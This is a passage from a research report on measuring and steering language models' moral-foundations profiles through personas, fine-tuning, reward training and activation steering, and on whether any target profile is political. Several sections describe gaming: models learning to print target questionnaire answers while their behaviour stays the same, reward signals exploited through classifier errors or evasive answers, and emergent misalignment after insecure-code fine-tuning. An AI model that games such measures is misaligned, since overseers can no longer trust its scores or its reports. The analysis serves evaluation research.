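Without a persona, the models' average gap is close to that of liberals at YourMorals (1.84), and their average full profile is about half as far from the liberal average as from the conservative one. This comparison is stronger evidence for a liberal default than most of the earlier ones because it uses the full MFQ. But the gap differs widely between models, at 3.07 for GPT-4.1 and only 0.33 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

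Persona 25 changed the model's profile to one with a narrower gap than real conservatives have. So even if a developer reaches her target exactly, a user can move the model off it by asking it, in a sentence or two, to be someone else.

Costa and colleagues suggest that robustness comes from post-training (the fine-tuning done after a model has learned to predict text) and that susceptibility comes from the earlier stage. The company behind a model accounts for 96% of the variation in robustness (on a logarithmic scale), while model size has no systematic effect. But companies also differ in their training text, so this is only indirect evidence that post-training is responsible. Susceptibility had no statistically significant link with the company, though 15 models are too few to rule one out. If Costa and colleagues are right, fine-tuning can make a model play each persona more consistently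 without making it less responsive to personas.

### Can a model supply a nation's profile?

The Nordic persona asks for views "typical" of Norwegians and relies on the model to represent those views accurately. *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (Aliah Zewail, Alexandra Figueroa, Jesse Graham and Mohammad Atari, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2026) tested this kind of accuracy for 48 countries. Graham and Atari also helped create the questionnaires.

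*Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) describes a comparison of language models' estimates with the answers of 90,802 people to questions on the six MFQ-2 foundations. The researchers weighted each country's answers to match its population by age and sex. They then asked versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o ten times per question how the average person in each country would answer, collecting 103,680 estimates. They ran similar tests with Meta's and Google's models.

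The models overestimated moral concerns in Western countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, particularly on care and authority, and underestimated them in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. They also underestimated equality and purity for most countries. The errors were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. With 4,666 more participants in nine countries, the team found that asking in local languages didn't remove the problem.

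The people in the main sample all answered online, and may be better educated and more globally connected than their compatriots. That would probably make them easier for a model to predict, so it is unlikely to explain the errors. A more serious limitation for this report is that the GPT models in the study date from 2024 or earlier.

Estimating how a Nigerian would answer differs from answering as one, but both draw on what the model has learned about Nigerians. A "typical Nigerian" persona would therefore probably miss by more than the Norwegian one did, and in a predictable direction. Dolan quotes Atari as suggesting that estimates may be more accurate for countries with a free press, which would make Norway one of the easier cases. For most other countries, a developer needs the survey averages both to set the target and to measure how far the persona misses it.

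### Training toward a target

To reach the target by fine-tuning instead, the developer needs a loss, a number that training tries to make smaller. A direct version penalizes the squared Mahalanobis distance from the target profile **t**:

L(θ) = (**x**(θ) − **t**)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (**x**(θ) − **t**) + β · KL(π_θ ‖ π₀)

θ stands for the model's weights, **x**(θ) for the profile those weights produce, and Σ for the human variances and covariances. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's output probabilities π_θ have moved from those of the original model π₀ on ordinary text. It keeps the model from losing its other abilities, and β sets the strength of this term.

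Training can follow this loss step by step if the scores come from the digit probabilities, because a small change in the weights then produces a small change in the score. Take the item from the first section on which a model gave probability 0.2 to "3", 0.7 to "4" and 0.1 to "5", for an expected score s of 3.9. Suppose the target t for that item is 3.0 and the loss is (s − t)². The model computes each probability from a raw number called a logit, and training changes the logit of digit k in proportion to

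−2(s − t) · p_k · (k − s)

This is +0.32 for "3", −0.13 for "4" and −0.20 for "5". The model becomes more likely to answer "3", and after enough steps the expected score reaches 3.0.

The calculation uses only one question and its six possible digits, so the loss doesn't measure how the model advises a user whose brother has stolen money, or what it writes about military service. Training may change those answers too, because they depend on the same weights, but the loss won't reflect the change. The model can reach a loss near zero by learning which digits to print after 30 particular sentences.

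The KL term penalizes changes in ordinary conversation, which makes training more likely to produce a model that answers the questionnaire differently but talks to users as before.

Setting targets for foundations rather than individual items creates another loophole, because different sets of answers can have the same sum. Six loyalty answers of 3.6 give the Norwegian sum of 21.6, and so do the answers 6, 6, 6, 1.6, 1 and 1. The loss is therefore the same for a model that gives moderate weight to every kind of loyalty and one that gives great weight to some kinds and little or none to others.

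A developer can test whether a model has learned more than the questionnaire by leaving some material out of training. She might train on 20 items and measure the other 10, reverse the scale, or switch from the MFQ to the vignettes that Kirgis used. If the model has moved to 21.6 on loyalty but judges the disloyal employee exactly as before, it has learned only how to answer the questionnaire.

### Rewards for moral answers

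The alternative is to reward what the model writes in ordinary conversations. The MFQ can't score an essay, so a second model has to rate each answer. Dognin, Rios and colleagues (2024) came close to training on the five foundations this way in *Contextual Moral Value Alignment Through Context-Based Aggregation*. They trained one classifier per foundation on human moral judgements, and each classifier scored answers from 0 to 1 for how well they conformed to its foundation. They then used reinforcement learning to train five copies of an open 12-billion-parameter model, each with a different classifier's score as its reward.

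The table shows the average reward on about 5,000 questions that the models had not seen in training.

| Foundation | Before training | After training on that foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 74.7% | 96.7% |
| Fairness | 85.2% | 92.4% |
| Loyalty | 74.4% | 98.2% |
| Authority | 91.6% | 98.8% |
| Purity | 78.4% | 93.1% |

All five scores rose, so reinforcement learning can push a model's writing toward a chosen foundation, or at least toward text the classifier scores highly. But the same classifiers supplied both the rewards and the final scores. If a classifier makes systematic errors, training will tend to reinforce answers that benefit from them, and the final scores will not reveal the problem. The classifiers also learned from labels that counted a neutral judgement as a good one, so an answer could get a high loyalty reward by avoiding the subject. The results cover each copy only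 on its own foundation, so the loyalty copy may also have moved on authority and purity, as Gemma 4 did.

Dognin and colleagues then added a step that resembles a target profile. Each user has a list of weights **c**, one per foundation, and the ideal model would maximize the weighted sum of the five rewards:

c₁r₁ + c₂r₂ + c₃r₃ + c₄r₄ + c₅r₅

In practice they trained another model to read the five copies' answers and the weights, then write a single reply. Its replies shared more wording with human-written reference answers than the replies of the other systems they tried. *Contextual Value Alignment via Multilayer Combinatorial Fusion* (2026) also starts from five fine-tuned models, one per moral value, but splits their answers into small moral statements and combines the scores of those statements. Comparing a reply with reference text is a weak test of whether it fits a profile, since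 a reply can use similar words and reach the opposite judgement.

A weighted sum also differs from a target, because raising the weight on loyalty makes the system prefer more loyalty without limit, whereas a target of 21.6 can be overshot. Preference training also sets a direction without a target, since it uses pairs of texts with one marked as better and gives no score to aim for. *Histoires Morales* (2025) used one form of it, direct preference optimization, to make a Mistral model favour either moral or immoral actions, and it worked about equally well in both directions.

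In *Value FULCRA*, Yao, Yi and colleagues (2023) built a reward around a different theory, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which include security, achievement and benevolence. GPT-4 labeled whether each of 5,000 model responses supported, opposed or did not involve each value, and people corrected the doubtful cases. An evaluator trained on those labels scores any response on the ten values. Alignment means reducing the distance between those scores and a target, so the reward stops rising once they match. The researchers scored responses instead of using questionnaires, which they considered unreliable for models because the answers depend too much on the wording of the prompt.

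*Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) extends this method to other sets of values. For the target, the researchers calculated the list of values closest to the responses people had preferred and furthest from those they had rejected, rather than using a survey. They then used reinforcement learning to move the model toward that target.

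Penalizing the distance of each response creates a problem of its own. Let v be the loyalty that one response expresses, from 0 to 1, and t the target. The average squared penalty is

E[(v − t)²] = (E[v] − t)² + Var(v)

The first term measures the difference between the model's average and the target, which is what the developer wants to reduce. The second penalizes any variation between responses. Suppose the target is 0.5. A model that sides firmly with loyalty in half of all dilemmas and firmly against it in the other half, depending on the facts, has the right average but still receives a penalty of 0.25, while a model that gives a noncommittal answer to every dilemma receives none. To avoid rewarding evasion, the developer would have to average over many responses first and penalize only the distance between that average and the target.

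None of these experiments used MFQ scores as the reward, and no published experiment appears to have done so. It is therefore unknown whether training toward a full MFQ profile would change a model's advice or only its questionnaire answers.

### Training that moves the profile by accident

Fine-tuning can change MFQ answers even when its purpose has nothing to do with morality. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, to write code with security flaws. Earlier research had found that such training makes models behave badly in unrelated conversations. As a control, they trained other copies on secure code. They then repeated the test with 100 personas.

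The models trained on insecure code moved toward the ends of the scale. GPT-4o answered 0 or 5 in 19% of cases before training and in 73% afterwards. Averaged over the four models, susceptibility rose by 70% and robustness fell by 75%. Their scores on a general knowledge test did not clearly fall, so a company that checked only for lost ability would have missed the change. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) also reports that MFQ-2 scores changed after training that made models misaligned, with the largest change on care.

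Harmless training on secure code had a smaller effect of the same kind. GPT-4o's share of 0s and 5s rose to 48%, and the four models' robustness fell by 60% on average. A developer who sets a profile and later fine-tunes the model to write better code would have to measure the profile again.

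## Whether a model's political answers follow its profile

A developer who raises a model's loyalty score by one point has changed how it answers six questions on the questionnaire. If its advice about a disloyal colleague and its answers about immigration change with the score, she has chosen those answers too by choosing the target. If they stay the same, the target has little political effect, even if it closely matches one side's average.

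Liberals and conservatives score differently on the questionnaire, but a model's scores may not be tied to its politics as people's are. Gemini, for example, ranked care and fairness first but showed no lean on the political scales that Neuman and colleagues gave it. Other researchers have looked for a link by changing a model's moral scores and checking what else changes, or by comparing questionnaire scores with what models do in ordinary tasks.

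### Building a vector from about 200 scenes

Andersen and Dichas built each steering vector from a single pair of sentences, and their vectors often moved the wrong foundations. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* used far more material, with 216 to 242 scenes of wrongdoing for each foundation. The researchers started from the Moral Foundations Vignettes, the one-sentence scenes that Kirgis also used. In one care scene, a girl laughs at another student who has forgotten her lines in a school play. GPT-5 mini wrote more scenes in the same style, and experts checked the results. The researchers also collected 216 scenes in which someone breaks only a social convention.

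To build the care vector, the researchers ran every scene through the model and recorded the activations **h** at the last token. At each layer, they subtracted the average for the convention scenes from the average for the care scenes:

**v** = mean(**h** for care scenes) − mean(**h** for convention scenes)

They then scaled each vector **v** to length 1. Each scene in both sets is a single sentence describing someone misbehaving, so the subtraction removes much of what the two sets have in common.

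The researchers tested the vectors on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. One measure was the AUC, the chance that a vector scores a random post with the label higher than a random comparison post. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In the models without fine-tuning, the median AUC ranged from 0.56 for loyalty to 0.61 for authority, even at the layers that separated the posts best. The vectors therefore carry only a little information about moral content in ordinary writing.

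### How far the scores moved

The steering equation is the one that Andersen and Dichas used, with a different way of setting the strength:

**h** ← **h** + ρ · r · **v**

Here r is the average length of the activations at that layer when the model reads ordinary web text, measured over 10,000 documents. A ρ of 0.1 therefore adds a vector one tenth as long as a typical activation. Scaling by r makes pushes comparable between models whose activations differ greatly in size.

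The researchers tested 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, all released in 2024 or 2025: the base and fine-tuned versions of two Llama 3.1 models, three Qwen2.5 models, one Qwen3 model and one Mistral model. Each model answered the MFQ-2 at seven steering strengths, from ρ = −0.2 to ρ = 0.2, with steering applied to one layer at a time. For each foundation, the researchers looked for layers where the score rose with ρ and a straight line explained at least 90% of the variation, and chose the one with the steepest rise. They found a suitable layer for 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation. The exceptions were care and authority in the fine-tuned Qwen3 model.

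This is a much better result than the single-pair vectors gave, but the straight lines are weak evidence on their own. A model's output usually changes smoothly, so a small push in almost any direction has a roughly linear effect. A search through dozens of layers will often find one where the effect is positive by chance. Testing random vectors at layers chosen by the same rule would show how much of the result depends on the moral content of the scenes.

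The scores also moved only a short way. The reported slope for the fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B is 1.42, so the strongest push moved a score by about

1.42 × 0.2 = 0.28 points

on the 1–5 scale. The same calculation gives 0.52 points for the fine-tuned Mistral model, but only 0.08 and 0.03 for the base versions of these two models. American liberals and conservatives at YourMorals differ by 0.65 points on care and 1.63 on purity, on a slightly longer scale. Persona prompts can move a profile further than that but often overshoot, while these vectors make small, fairly predictable changes.

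Some foundations were harder to move than others. In the fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, the same amount of steering changed authority less than a fifth as much as it changed care. Fine-tuning made all the Qwen models two to four times harder to steer, but made Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral easier to steer.

**General ability** fell only slightly. The researchers gave 11 of the steered models 2,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Within the range used for the moral scores, no model lost more than 2.25 percentage points, and nine lost less than one. Doubling the strongest push lowered scores by up to 5.2 points. The result for the fine-tuned Qwen3 model means little, because it got only 26% of the questions right before steering and guessing would give 25%. The researchers acknowledge that they did not thoroughly test for other side effects, such as changes in bias, toxic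 language or refusals.

They also tried steering more selectively with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that break a model's activations into thousands of features. Many of these features respond to one recognizable kind of text, such as graphic descriptions of suffering or definitions of roles and ranks. For each foundation, the researchers combined the ten features closest to its vector and steered with that combination instead. In 17 of 20 cases, this moved the score more than the original vector did. It also reduced general ability more in one model, the fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, which lost up to 3.45 points on MMLU.

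### Does a push move only one foundation?

The published slopes show how each push changed its target foundation, but not whether a push toward loyalty also raised authority, as it did when Andersen and Dichas steered Gemma 4.

The researchers measured how well the models' internal vectors separated posts about one foundation from posts about another, in units of the standard deviation within each group. Loyalty and authority were only 0.06 to 0.27 apart in all 14 models, whereas purity and authority were 0.82 apart in the fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. A developer who wants a model that values loyalty to friends but is sceptical of authority may find that the model doesn't clearly distinguish the two internally.

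Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 of the 14 models. The researchers suggest that training on text and fine-tuning both reward compliance with rules, which would draw fairness, loyalty and authority together. Pushing such a model toward fairness could therefore raise authority too. Because the two are associated with opposite political sides among Americans, the political effects might partly cancel out.

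### One fairness vector for two kinds of fairness

The MFQ-2 has no single fairness score, but the researchers built a single fairness vector. To measure its effect, they averaged the equality and proportionality items.

A rise in the average of the equality and proportionality scores can come from either scale, and the two are associated with opposite political sides. Equality could even fall while the average rises, if proportionality rises by more. A target set on that average has the same ambiguity.

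Fairness scenes in the original collection include a student copying a classmate's exam answers and a marathon runner taking a shortcut to win. Both are about cheating, which the MFQ-2 covers under proportionality, rather than some people having more money than others, the main subject of the equality items. The fairness vector may therefore affect proportionality more than equality, but confirming this would require separate scores for the two scales.

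### From moral scores to values and ideology

The researchers also tested whether steering changes answers to other questionnaires, using a new vector. They built it by subtracting the average activations for authority scenes from those for care scenes. Adding the vector moves the model toward care, and subtracting it moves the model toward authority. They use it to represent the whole contrast between individualizing and binding foundations, although it includes only one foundation from each group.

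The researchers chose the layer where the push best separated the models' care and authority scores. Applying the push at that layer, they gave the models a 21-item questionnaire on Schwartz's ten basic values and one question about political views, answered from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative). Because they chose the layer without looking at these answers, any effect on the answers is stronger evidence than the 68 straight lines.

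They made six predictions about values. A push toward care should raise universalism (concern for all people and for nature), benevolence (concern for people close to oneself) and the broader group that contains both. It should lower tradition, conformity and the broader conservation group that contains them. The answer to the political question should become more liberal, so the slope should be negative. For each model, the table shows how many of the six value scores moved as predicted and the slope for political ideology.

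| Model | Base: values as predicted | Base: ideology slope | Fine-tuned: values as predicted | Fine-tuned: ideology slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6 of 6 | +0.16 | 6 of 6 | +0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6 of 6 | +0.19 | 6 of 6 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6 of 6 | −0.68 | 5 of 6 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 6 of 6 | −0.59 | 5 of 6 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 6 of 6 | −0.67 | 3 of 6 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3 30B | 1 of 6 | +0.15 | 2 of 6 | +0.14 |
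| Mistral 7B | 0 of 6 | +0.09 | 6 of 6 | −0.26 |

The values moved as predicted in 64 of 84 cases, or 76%. Ideology did so in only 4 of 14 models.

The figure of 76% makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the six scores are not independent. The broader score for universalism and benevolence is their average, and the researchers expressed every value relative to a model's average rating, so when some values rise others have to fall. It is safer to count models, and for ten of the 14, at least five predictions were right. If the direction in each model were decided by a coin toss, ten or more models would match the predicted direction about 9% of the time. The transfer to Schwartz's values is therefore likely but not certain.

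Some of that transfer is also unsurprising, because the two questionnaires partly measure the same things. Schwartz's conformity value covers obedience, and his benevolence value covers care for others. A model that gives more weight to care on one questionnaire should also do so on the other.

The main text claims more broadly that steering can "reliably modulate" related constructs, including political ideology, and that the results recover the human link between binding foundations and conservatism. The ideology results don't support this. Steering did not change the answers of four fine-tuned models. Of the ten whose answers did change, four moved in the predicted direction and six in the opposite one, about what chance would produce. Even the largest effect was small. In the base Qwen2.5 7B, going from the strongest push toward authority to the strongest push toward care made the answer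 more liberal by 0.27 points (0.68 × 0.4) on the seven-point scale.

In an appendix, the researchers offer two explanations for the weak ideology result. One is that a single question is a noisy measure. The noise can't come from random sampling, because they calculated each answer from the model's probabilities and would get the same result every time. But a single question can have odd wording whose effect a longer scale would average out, so this explanation is plausible and easy to test with more questions.

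The other explanation is that fine-tuning discourages models from describing their own politics. This fits the Qwen2.5 family well, since all three base versions became more liberal when pushed toward care and none of the fine-tuned versions moved. But it can't explain the base models that moved the wrong way, because they had no such fine-tuning. For Qwen3 and Mistral, the vector may not have worked, since most or all of the value scores moved the wrong way too. The two base Llama models are harder to explain, because all six of their value scores moved as predicted and they still placed themselves slightly further to the right.

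Steering may also change a fine-tuned model's answers about rent control or border policy even if the model declines to call itself liberal or conservative. The experiment didn't include policy questions, so it doesn't show whether a new moral profile would affect the answers that matter most to users.

### Do the scores describe a model at all?

We can expect a model's political answers to follow its questionnaire profile only if the scores reflect something stable in the model. Psychologists call this a latent variable, a trait that can't be observed directly but causes observable behaviour. *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (2024) explains that questionnaires measure such a trait through the answers it is supposed to cause. If a person's concern for loyalty shapes her answers to all six loyalty items, those answers should be consistent with one another,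 and the same concern should influence her behaviour.

Factor analysis can check whether a model's answers correlate in the way that human answers do. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) summarizes two such studies, including the one on cognitive phantoms. Both gave models personality tests and found arbitrary factors that did not match those in human data. If the same is true of the MFQ, the sum of six loyalty answers may not measure loyalty.

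These were personality tests, however. Factor analysis also depends on differences between individuals, and it is unclear what would count as a sample of individuals when all the answers come from one model. Another study that Jung and colleagues cite created a sample by giving models many personas, and found a personality test reliable and valid for 8 of 18 models. The result may therefore depend on how researchers create the differences between individuals.

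*Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (Nunes, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) compared models' MFQ scores with their judgements of particular acts. The researchers ran GPT-4 (the June 2023 version) and Claude 2.1 200 times each. In each run, a single conversation, the model answered the 30-item MFQ and rated how wrong the acts in 68 of the vignettes were, from 1 to 5. The MFQ came first in half the runs. Claude produced 158 usable runs and GPT-4 more than 180. The researchers dropped Gemini Pro and Llama 2, which rarely produced usable answers.

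They first used Cronbach's alpha to check whether the answers within each test were consistent. The table shows the averages over the foundations, with human figures from earlier studies.

| Respondent | Alpha on the MFQ | Alpha on the vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

These figures are above the usual minimum of 0.70, except for Claude's MFQ answers. Nunes and colleagues then used each run's five MFQ scores to predict its vignette ratings. In people, the scores explain 17% to 38% of the variation in the ratings, and each foundation's score predicts the ratings of vignettes about that foundation. In the models, the scores explained about 10% at most, and usually much less. GPT-4's care score did not predict how severely it judged cruelty. Claude's purity score predicted its ratings for every foundation, which looks more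 like a general tendency to give high numbers than a concern with purity.

Nunes and colleagues call this hypocrisy, meaning a conflict between abstract values and concrete judgements, though they acknowledge that deception is probably the wrong description of what a model does. A more serious problem with the comparison to people is that the human figures come from people with different morals, while the model figures come from repeated runs of one model. Suppose a model gives care a score of about 4 in every run and always judges cruelty severely. Its principles and judgements agree, but because its scores barely vary, they explain almost none of the variation in its judgements.

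The runs did vary consistently within each test, since the alphas would otherwise have been low. But when a model answers dozens of items in one reply, the numbers it has already written are part of its input, and it may continue in the same range. The study therefore shows that whatever varied between runs on one test did not carry over to the other, but leaves open whether a model with a high loyalty score judges disloyalty more severely than a model with a low one.

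Jung and colleagues came closer to answering that question because they compared different models and used realistic tasks. They tested 17 models, most of them released in 2024 or 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and versions of Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral. Each model took the MFQ and separate tests of sexism and racism, five times each.

The models passed some basic checks. When the researchers rephrased the items, most models changed their answers no more than a group of 150 Americans did. Ending the prompt with a question mark instead of a colon usually left at least three quarters of the answers unchanged. But reversing the order of the options changed many answers. On the sexism test, Qwen2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers.

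Scores on the different tests also correlated roughly as they do in people. Models with higher authority scores tended to score higher on benevolent sexism, the belief that women are pure and need men's protection (a correlation of 0.43). Models with higher fairness scores tended to score lower on hostile sexism (−0.37). With only 17 models, either correlation could be due to chance. A tendency to agree with statements regardless of content could also produce the positive correlation with authority, but not the negative one with fairness.

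To test whether the scores matched behaviour, the researchers asked each model for advice on moral dilemmas, such as whether to report a colleague's poor work to a manager. Some dilemmas came from an existing collection and others from Reddit. GPT-4o then judged whether the advice supported the relevant foundation. For example, advice not to stand up to a boss counted as support for authority. If the MFQ works for models as it does for people, models with higher authority scores should give such advice more often.

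For every foundation, the correlation between models' MFQ scores and their advice was weak or negative. Scores on the racism and sexism tests were no better at predicting models' behaviour. Models that scored lower on the racism test often recommended richer neighbourhoods to white users than to Black users. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored low on sexism but still filled reference letters for women with words about warmth and kindness, a stereotype that can hurt women's chances of being hired.

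This is the most direct evidence against reading a model's MFQ score as a guide to its behaviour, but the comparison covered only 16 models, after the researchers excluded one that did not follow the task instructions. In a sample that small, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as zero or below roughly one time in seven. The advice is also an imperfect measure of the foundations. A model may advise a user not to confront her boss because she could lose her job, which has nothing to do with respect for authority.

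Jung and colleagues suggest that direct questions about sensitive subjects trigger a model's safety training, but ordinary tasks such as writing a letter do not. A company may therefore have taught its model to reject sexist statements without changing the letters the model writes. Similarly, a developer who trains a model on MFQ answers could change how it answers the questionnaire without changing how it handles ordinary tasks.

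These findings come from comparing unsteered models, so they don't rule out that steering a model changes its scores and its advice together. A steering vector changes the activations whatever the prompt is about, so it could affect advice as well as questionnaire answers. But a developer couldn't tell from the score alone whether the advice had changed.

### Moral personas and Dutch parties

*Moral Priming* (Kwakernaak, 2026), a bachelor's thesis from Leiden University, tested models on the StemWijzer, an online tool that compares a voter's answers to 30 policy statements with those of the political parties. The version for the October 2025 Dutch election covered 24 parties.

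Kwakernaak had Claude 3.5 Haiku write short descriptions of undecided voters, one for each possible combination of the five foundations and one with no moral concerns. Each of the 32 descriptions had five versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4 and Mistral Large 3 then filled in the StemWijzer on behalf of every voter, answering "agree", "neutral" or "disagree". All the prompts were in Dutch, and none named a party.

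The moral descriptions changed the policy answers. Voters described as valuing only care, fairness or both were nearly always closest to GroenLinks-PvdA, an alliance of the Greens and Labour. Voters described as valuing only loyalty, authority or purity were near a different group of parties. In Gemini's answers, voters who combined loyalty with purity were closest to the PVV, Geert Wilders's anti-immigration party. So the models linked individualizing concerns to the left and at least some binding concerns to the right, as moral foundations theory would predict.

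The strength of the link depended on the model. The table shows how many of each model's 160 voters had each party among their three closest matches by the StemWijzer's method of counting identical answers.

| Model | GroenLinks-PvdA | PVV |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 102 | 53 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 95 | 46 |
| Grok 4 | 69 | 53 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54 | 96 |

Three of the models' answers therefore placed the same set of voters mostly on the left, but Gemini's matched them with the PVV more often than with GroenLinks-PvdA. The scoring method affects some of the other parties' results because it treats a neutral answer as a complete mismatch with a party that took a position. Claude gave 1,659 neutral answers out of 4,800, and Grok gave 497. But two other scoring methods gave similar counts for GroenLinks-PvdA and the PVV.

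The wording of a description mattered more for some foundations than for others. Kwakernaak coded the answers as 1, 0 and −1 and measured how much they varied between the five versions of each voter. The average variance was 0.06 for voters who valued only care and 0.24 for those who valued only loyalty. Apparently a concern for suffering implied much the same policies however Claude phrased it, while loyalty could be interpreted in more ways.

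The thesis supports a connection between moral language and policy answers, but the descriptions weren't purely moral. The authority voter, for example, wants authoritative leaders and a government that fulfils its role properly. A model could choose policies that match those political wishes without linking authority to conservatism. The descriptions also contained no MFQ scores, and Kwakernaak did not give the models the questionnaire, so the results can't show how much an answer changes when a score rises by one point.

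Filling in a form for someone else also differs from answering a user's question. The models may have drawn on what they had learned about how people with such concerns vote. According to Nunes and colleagues, earlier work by Gabriel Simmons found that telling a model to be liberal or conservative changes which foundations its text emphasizes, which shows the same kind of learned association in reverse. A model can learn how morals and politics go together in people without its own answers following that pattern.

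The StemWijzer could also test that connection. A researcher could use activation steering or fine-tuning to give a model a liberal profile and then a conservative one, confirm the change on the MFQ, and ask the model for its own answers to the 30 statements without describing a voter. If its answers were closest to the same parties under both profiles, the steering would have changed the profile without changing the model's politics.

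## The argument that every target profile takes a political side

Suppose the developer settles on five scores and a colleague objects that any five would have been political. His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Liberals and conservatives have different average scores on the foundations.
2. A target profile is a point in the same space as those averages, so it is either closer to one of them or equally far from both.
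3. No point is neutral in itself. Anyone who calls a target neutral has already chosen a population, a way of measuring distance and a version of the questionnaire.
4. A model's scores carry over to what it says to users.
5. Therefore, setting a target is a political choice.

The evidence for the first premise is strong among Americans in general, though weaker among Black Americans. The second premise is true of any set of scores. The fourth premise has the least support. In the comparison by Jung and colleagues, models' MFQ scores barely predicted their advice, and the steering in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* moved political self-descriptions in the expected direction in only four of 14 models.

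Even if all four premises were true, the conclusion would still be unclear, because "a political choice" can mean several things.

### Three meanings of taking a side

A target can correlate with a side, meaning it is closer to that side's average. It can benefit a side, meaning the side gains votes or support because the model has that profile. Or the developer can choose it to favour a side.

Suppose a developer runs a chatbot for people in distress and sets its care score at 4.5 so that it never makes light of suffering. The average care score is 3.68 for liberals and 3.03 for conservatives, so her target is closer to the liberal average. But she didn't choose it to help liberals, and they gain nothing from it unless the chatbot's political answers change too. One test of her motive is whether she would keep the score after learning that conservatives had the higher average. A developer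 who picked 4.5 to help liberals might change it.

The first two premises show that most targets correlate with a side, at least to a small degree. Showing that a target benefits a side requires the fourth premise and two further claims: that the changed answers favour one side's positions, and that users change their opinions or votes as a result. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which politically biased models influenced users' opinions and decisions, so the second claim is plausible. Evidence is lacking for the link between the profile and the political answers.

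A target profile may also benefit a political side it doesn't resemble. For example, a liberal candidate who wants conservative votes may get better speeches from a model that gives weight to loyalty and authority.

None of the premises concerns the developer's reasons, so the argument can't show that every target is partisan in intent. If the third premise holds, the argument shows only that she has to make decisions that liberals and conservatives may dispute.

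### Many profiles are equally far from both sides

One reply to the colleague is that there is a midpoint between the liberal and conservative averages at YourMorals. This profile scores 3.36 on care, 3.39 on fairness, 2.63 on loyalty, 2.72 on authority and 2.19 on purity, and is 1.23 points from each group by simple distance.

Fisher and colleagues argue that moderate views are a political position too, so the middle of the spectrum isn't neutral. The scores partly support this, because the midpoint is only 0.1 points from the average American moderate's score. A developer who chose the midpoint would favour neither liberals nor conservatives, but her model would resemble moderates more than either group. That is a problem if neutrality means favouring no viewpoint at all, but a smaller one if she aims to be fair between the two main sides.

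The midpoint is also only one of many balanced profiles. If **L** is the liberal average and **C** the conservative one, a profile **x** is equally far from both whenever

(**L** − **C**) · **x** = (|**L**|² − |**C**|²) / 2

With the YourMorals averages, this becomes

0.65 × care + 0.74 × fairness − 0.98 × loyalty − 1.20 × authority − 1.63 × purity = −4.71

Infinitely many sets of scores satisfy the equation. The table shows three of them.

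| Balanced profile | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity | Distance from each group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | 3.36 | 3.39 | 2.63 | 2.72 | 2.19 | 1.2 | 0.86 |
| Maximum care and fairness | 5.00 | 5.00 | 3.06 | 3.06 | 3.06 | 2.8 | 1.94 |
| Equal scores | 1.95 | 1.95 | 1.95 | 1.95 | 1.95 | 2.6 | 0.00 |

All three profiles are neutral by simple distance, but by the individualizing–binding gap, the second is slightly beyond the average liberal (1.84) and the third is close to the average conservative (−0.12). A developer could therefore pick a profile that clearly leans one way on the gap and truthfully report that it is equally far from both groups.

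**The choice of population** matters as well. The midpoint gives each side equal weight, whatever its size. An average over people gives more weight to the larger side. In a population made up only of liberals and conservatives, with a liberal share of p, the average gap would be

1.84p − 0.12(1 − p)

The figure is 0.86 if the two sides are equal in number, 1.06 if 60% of people are liberal, and 0.66 if 40% are. Weighting each side equally and weighting each person equally are both reasonable ideas of fairness, but the larger side has a reason to prefer weighting each person equally.

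The answer also depends on the version of the questionnaire. In the Project Implicit data, the liberal gap is wider than the conservative gap by 1.03 points on the relevance items and 1.65 points on the agreement items. A balanced fairness score on the old MFQ does not show how a model would divide the bonus, which only the MFQ-2's equality and proportionality scores address.

The third premise is therefore true, but it doesn't make every choice equally partisan. Once the developer has named her population, measure and questionnaire, anyone can check whether the target is balanced by that standard, and try other standards. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that anyone who wants a model to reflect human disagreement should state whose judgements define success, whether those of a whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup.

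### Where the Norwegian average falls

The Norwegian averages that Andersen and Dichas used as a target come from a real population that took no part in American politics. Per item, on the 0–5 scale, they are 3.45 for care, 3.50 for fairness, 2.60 for loyalty, 2.67 for authority and 2.33 for purity. The gap is

(3.45 + 3.50) / 2 − (2.60 + 2.67 + 2.33) / 3 = 0.94

To place it between the American groups, subtract the conservative gap and divide by the difference between the two groups' gaps:

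(0.94 + 0.12) / (1.84 + 0.12) = 0.54

The average Norwegian is therefore 54% of the way from the average American conservative to the average American liberal. The Norwegian gap is 0.08 points above the midpoint between those two groups, and it falls between the gaps for American moderates (0.89) and libertarians (0.99).

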